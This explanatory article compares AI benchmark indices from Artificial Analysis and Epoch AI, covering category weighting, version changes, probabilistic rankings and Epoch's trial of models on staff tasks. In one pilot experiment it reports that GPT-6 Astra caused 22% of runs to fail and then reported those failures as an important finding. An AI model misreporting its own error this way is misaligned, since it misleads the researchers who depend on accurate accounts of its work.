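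A category score can also differ a lot from the total. Raschka, who tracks the index on his website, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The four categories have equal weights. Raising knowledge work to 55% and giving the others 15% each would raise the model's overall score to about 32, while doing the same for science would lower it to about 21.

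Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, even when the name is the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade some of its tests, which raised scores slightly. A comparison by Willison put GLM-5.2 at 53 by August 17. The version in use by November had nine tests. It dropped GPQA Diamond, SciCode and GDPval-AA and used harder versions of several others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 60. Fable 5 also scored 60 in June, but on an easier set of tests, so the matching scores don't show that the models are equal.

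Two careful testers can also disagree about first place within a week of each other. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra. A week later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields they consider the most valuable uses of advanced AI, such as chip design, biology and trading. They deliberately left out other fields, including government and real estate.

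### Epoch AI's index and its own work

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and puts models and tests on a common scale. A model that leads another overall can trail it in a particular subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable.

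In November, Epoch AI changed the calculation to give the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both had scored 169 in October. They report a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. These probabilities describe ability on the benchmarks in the index, and they can be high even when two models are equally useful for a particular job.

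Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analyzing data centers and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task. The researchers checked each result against a list of requirements that they would apply to a person's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average, although the index gave a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was better.

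With so few tasks, two models can tie even if one is better. If the gap between them had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 25/√11 ≈ 7.5 points. GPT-6 Astra could therefore be several points better at such work and still tie.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

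Benchmark results can differ from performance in office work because benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and companies can train their models for well-known tests. Much of Epoch AI's work calls for judgment instead. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that only checked whether its code ran might have given it a full score.

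Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix what is wrong. The average also leaves out work that AI already does well enough. The researchers removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job. Adding one fully solved task to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%.
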